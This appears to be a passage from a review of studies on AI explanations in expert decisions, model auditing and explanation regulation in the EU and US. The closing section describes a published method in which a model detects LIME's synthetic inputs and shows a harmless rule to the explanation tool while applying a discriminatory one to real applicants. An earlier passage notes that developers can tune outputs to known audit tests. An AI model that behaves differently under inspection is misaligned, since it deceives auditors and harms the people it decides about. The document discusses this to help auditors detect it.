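Larger experiments with experts have used heatmaps. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged the likely causes. Each clinician was assigned two cases without a model, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

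*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In one, 48 Siemens factory workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap.

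| Experts | Accuracy without the model | With its prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Radiologists | Not tested | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Factory workers | Not tested | 88.6% | 96.3% |

(The last two rows give balanced accuracy, which counts images with and without a fault equally.)

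The heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from the biased models. Jabbour and colleagues estimated the improvement at 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be a useful benefit or a slight harm. For one patient without pneumonia, the heatmap gave a visible warning by highlighting bones instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Even a clinician who understood the warning could only ignore the prediction and rely on their own judgement, which was right 73% of the time.

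The neurosurgeons improved significantly when they saw the model's predictions, but adding heatmaps brought no significant further improvement. They saw the heatmaps last, so any small gain could have come from looking at the scan again.

Heatmaps clearly helped the radiologists, mainly by leading them to accept more of the model's correct predictions. Those with heatmaps followed 82.1% of its correct predictions, compared with 72.4% for those without, but overruled only 50.8% of its wrong ones, compared with 57.7%. The reported accuracies imply that the model classified 45 of the 50 X-rays correctly, so radiologists with heatmaps averaged about 4.4 more right answers on those 45 and about 0.3 fewer on the other five. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the whole benefit came from fewer false alarms.

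Only the factory workers clearly caught more of the model's errors. With heatmaps, they overruled 96.9% of its wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% without. The model made only about five errors in 200 images, so workers with heatmaps caught about half an error more on average.

A factory heatmap is also easier to check than a medical one. It marked places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one, and workers had a picture of a faultless board, so they could confirm that a component was missing just by looking. A radiologist shown a highlighted patch of lung still has to decide whether it is a lesion. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, close to the 7.7 for workers. This suggests that the benefit depended more on having something to compare than on years of experience.

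Some trials can't test whether explanations help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, so participants had no wrong advice to catch.

### What happens across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

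Adding an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison, and neither did the type of participant. Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that researchers put less effort into studying explanations goes further than their evidence. Results varied greatly between experiments, and they acknowledge that they had too few experiments to detect whether explanations help only with certain kinds of AI. An average over heatmaps on X-rays and highlighted words in hotel reviews could hide a benefit in one of them.

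Whether people or the AI were better at the task did matter. In a set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people working alone correctly classified 55% of hotel reviews as fake or genuine, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. For bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

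If that is right, a specialist who outperforms a model is well suited to review it, but a hospital that adopts a model because it outperforms the hospital's doctors can't assume that those doctors will catch the model's remaining errors.

### Overriding a faulty score

Laboratory participants know they are in an experiment, and their decisions usually have no consequences for anyone else. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study real decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how workers on a child welfare hotline decided which calls to investigate. In August 2016, the county had introduced a tool that gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. In the highest-risk cases, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

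The county later discovered that the tool had been calculating some of its inputs incorrectly because certain database searches had returned zero when they should have found a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The workers had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation if the score was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it.

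Unlike many experimental participants, the workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. A worker might have found a record that the tool had counted as zero. This extra information is a plausible reason for their success, but the study didn't test it.

Most of the score errors were small. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have displayed, regardless of what later happened to the child. The study therefore shows that workers resisted some faulty scores, but it does not show whether their decisions protected more children.

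De-Arteaga and colleagues place this result between automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes. They note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and aircraft cockpits, where a person could in principle work out the right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of people's behaviour, where even a good model is often wrong.

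### Does giving feedback change trust?

Letting people adjust a model can reduce algorithm aversion. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) cites a 2018 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. That willingness helps when the algorithm is better than the person. But people who are more willing to use a model won't necessarily notice its errors, and they may check less carefully if they feel in control.

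Honeycutt and colleagues tested how giving feedback affects people's opinion of a model. In their first experiment, 107 lay people reviewed a program that supposedly detected faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. The researchers told some participants that the program was learning from their feedback, but it never changed, and its accuracy stayed at 80%.

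People who redrew boxes were more likely to think the program had got worse. According to the paper's abstract, they also trusted it less and thought it less accurate, but in the experiment's tests the difference in trust was not significant, and the difference in perceived accuracy narrowly missed significance. An earlier version of the study found both effects. Whether people believed the program was learning made no significant difference.

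Two further experiments, with 144 lay people and 94 university students, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants corrected its list of the five most relevant words. Correcting the words had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

The clearest result is that people misjudged the program's progress. Its accuracy stayed the same in all three experiments, but people thought it fell over three rounds in the face task and rose in both text experiments. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people resent fixing obvious mistakes but are more accepting when there is no single correct answer. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as whether the program displayed reasons. Whatever the cause, an expert's impression that a model has improved after their corrections is poor evidence that it has.

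### Why a good explanation may not help

Checking an explanation takes effort, and people often seem not to spend extra time on it. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study took a median of about ten seconds per X-ray, with or without a heatmap. The researchers reasonably present this as no loss of productivity, but it also leaves little time to ask why the model highlighted a particular area. Furby and colleagues found that dermatologists changed fewer concepts in later cases. The researchers think the dermatologists had learned how the model worked, though they would also have changed fewer concepts if they were getting tired.

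People who are already confident in their own answer have less reason to read an explanation. Bogani and colleagues suspect that this limited the benefit for emails, which most people judge every day. With the sparrows, participants who could change concepts were also more confident than unaided participants. This added confidence is useful only if it is greater for right answers than for wrong ones, and the overall ratings don't show whether it was.

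Over-reliance is hard to prevent because an explanation can look sensible when the prediction is wrong. A clinician would expect the heatmap to highlight the lungs if the model had found pneumonia, but it would look much the same if the model had mistaken fluid from heart failure for pneumonia. The biased models highlighted the wrong part of the body, but to benefit from that clue, a clinician still had to know what the colours meant, see that bone was irrelevant to the diagnosis and conclude that the prediction was unreliable.

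Vague concepts also make it hard to tell a model's mistake from a difference in interpretation. Two of the email concepts were "operational tone" and "problem alert", and careful readers could disagree about whether a message had either. Feedzai's fraud analysts seem to have had the same trouble with "good customer history". A hospital could test a concept before using it by having several radiologists label the same X-rays independently. If they often disagree about whether "fluid" is present, a radiologist who changes that concept may only be replacing one reasonable reading with another.

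## What does an auditor need to check a model and its corrections?

A hospital that corrects a model may want someone outside the development team to check the correction. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as assessing a specific claim against evidence. For the asthma correction, the claim could be that asthma no longer affects anyone's predicted risk and that predictions for patients without asthma are unchanged. How much of this claim an auditor can check depends on what the developer lets them see.

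### Outputs, weights and history

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal values, and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts the training data as part of white-box access. Because definitions vary between papers, an audit report should list exactly what the auditor had access to.

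An auditor who can see only the model's outputs can test the asthma claim by submitting pairs of patient records that differ only in asthma. The constructed regression has three yes-or-no inputs, so four pairs cover every possible patient. With 46 such inputs there would be about 35 trillion pairs, so the auditor would have to sample them. If asthma still affected the predictions for 1% of patients, a random sample of 299 pairs would have a 95% chance of including at least one such patient (1 − 0.99^299 = 0.95). If it affected 0.1%, the auditor would need 2,995 pairs for the same chance.

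*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least access to the system's outputs, because they are concrete evidence of how it behaves. But Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't tell whether the developer corrected the network or added a rule that changes its output.

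An auditor who has the regression's weights can see that the asthma weight is zero, which confirms the first part of the claim for every patient. A deep network has no such weight, but the auditor can use gradients to search for patients whose predictions still depend on asthma. They can also test whether a classifier can detect asthma from the network's internal values. Failure to detect it is some evidence that the network ignores asthma, though a better classifier might succeed. Even if the classifier does detect asthma, the network may not use that information.

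To see what the clinician changed, the auditor needs the weights from both before and after the correction. Casper and colleagues recommend providing both versions, along with any data the developer used for the fix. In the regression, the two versions differ by one number. In a retrained network, almost every weight may differ, so the auditor has to compare predictions instead, and needs paired training runs to separate the correction's effect from chance.

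Casper and colleagues base their case on a survey of techniques. They did not ask auditors with different levels of access to examine the same model, so the paper doesn't show how many more faults the extra access would reveal.

Few outside auditors get this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access to the most advanced models still depends on the developer's discretion and often covers only outputs. A hospital that buys a model usually has its own logs but not the weights or training data, so it can see which predictions changed after an update but not why. The developer may not see how the model behaves in the hospital. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that nobody has a complete view of a complex system.

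Developers are right to worry about leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do at reactors, or run their tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. An auditor could also write tests using a mock model and mock data, then have those tests run on the real model and data.

### A record of the asthma correction

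An auditor can check a correction much more easily if the hospital recorded it at the time. For the constructed regression, the record could look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry for the asthma correction |
|---|---|
| Who | The clinician who requested the change, the engineer who made it and the person who approved it |
| What | Asthma weight changed from −0.7 to 0, with every other weight left alone |
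| Why | Past asthma patients survived because they received intensive care, which patients sent home would not get |
| Versions | Copies of the model before and after, and of the training data |
| Tests fixed in advance | Matching patients with and without asthma get the same risk, and no prediction changes for patients without asthma |
| Changed cases | A list of test patients whose predictions changed, with both values |

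The hospital needs to choose the tests before seeing the results, because otherwise it could report only the ones the new model passed. The tests should not require the corrected model to match the original's accuracy on the old records. The change the clinician wanted makes the model fit those records slightly worse, so such a test would reject a correction that worked as intended.

The list of changed cases helps both the clinician and the auditor. Suppose the hospital admits patients with a predicted risk of at least 8% and runs both versions of the model on 1,000 earlier patients, 100 of whom had asthma.

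| Patients with asthma | Number | Risk before | Risk after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither over 65 nor low oxygen | 50 | 2.4% | 4.7% | Home both times |
| Over 65 | 30 | 6.3% | 11.9% | Home, then admission |
| Low oxygen | 12 | 10.0% | 18.2% | Admission both times |
| Over 65 and low oxygen | 8 | 23.1% | 37.8% | Admission both times |

The correction changes 100 predictions but only 30 decisions, and a clinician could read those 30 records in an afternoon. The first row may matter more, because a clinician who sees that 50 patients with asthma would still go home might decide that a weight of zero is too low.

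### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in credit, employment and medicine. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically while they operate. The logs help people reconstruct what happened to a particular patient, but they don't have to include a clinician's reason for changing a weight. Annex IV also requires the developer to document relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

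Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

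None of these three duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by safety legislation. According to National Law Review, the first group includes credit assessment and the second includes medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption could discourage a company from redesigning a flawed older model, although editing one weight might not count as a significant change.

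The AI Act's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers only Annex III systems, so it excludes a pneumonia model that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The 2026 regulation didn't postpone this article, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

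The 2026 regulation gives auditors unusually strong access to the systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly. Officials can enter a company's premises, copy its data and records, demand access to the system and ask staff to explain it. The office can also appoint independent auditors. These powers would help an auditor obtain old model versions and test results, if the company had kept them.

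### Reasons for refusing credit

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

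The court suggested that a company could tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. A lender can work this out even for an opaque network by changing an input, such as the customer's income, and running the network again. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation unrelated to the decision, but they don't require the lender to use an interpretable model.

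American lenders must give a refused applicant specific reasons, and can't simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation of this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

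The interpretation also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. They may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who barely passed or for all applicants. The constructed example below shows that this choice can change which reasons they select.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
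| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 20 | 18 |
| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 38 |

The applicant lost the most points on length of residence (15) compared with those who barely passed, and on income (25) compared with all applicants. Both results are accurate, and the lender may use either method. A deep network doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender using one must first choose an attribution method, and those methods often give different results.

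CFPB guidance (2022) confirmed that lenders owe applicants specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that document as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the agency's advice on complex algorithms but did not remove the rule requiring lenders to give those reasons.

### Medical changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer of medical AI in the United States can get approval for some future changes before making them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) that a plan for such changes describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each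 one. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA added a section on version control when it first finalised the guidance.

These plans resemble the record for the asthma correction, with the tests chosen before the change. They suit predictable updates, such as retraining a model each year on new X-rays. A manufacturer that hadn't anticipated the asthma problem probably couldn't have included the correction in its plan, and might have to file a new submission to make it.

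| Rule | What an organisation must provide | Explanation of the model's mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information for interpreting and using the output | Not in full |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Means for people to interpret, override and stop the system | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
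| GDPR, as interpreted by the court | The procedure actually applied and how it used personal data | Only in terms the person can understand |
| US credit rule | The principal reasons for refusal | No |
| FDA change plans (optional) | Planned changes, methods and likely impact | No |

An organisation could therefore meet all of these requirements with a network that nobody can follow from input to output.

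### Convenient explanations and complete records

A lender allowed to choose its explanation method can pick the one with the least embarrassing results. It might tell an applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, but not that a different postcode would have too. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can also deceive an auditor outright, with a model that detects the artificial copies of a case that LIME creates. The model applies a harmless rule to those copies and a discriminatory one to real people, so LIME's explanation shows the harmless rule.

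An auditor can make this harder by requiring the lender to choose its explanation method in advance, and by testing the stated reasons on realistic applications. If the lender says that income was the reason for a refusal, the auditor can raise the income and check whether the application is approved. The auditor should also change factors the lender didn't mention, because the lender may have picked a convenient reason from several true ones.

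Even good records cover only what somebody thought to change or test. A hospital could document the asthma correction perfectly while its network still underestimated the risk for patients with a history of chest pain. More paperwork wouldn't reveal that error, but if a clinician discovered it later, the hospital could use its logs and saved versions to find the patients it had sent home because of the error.
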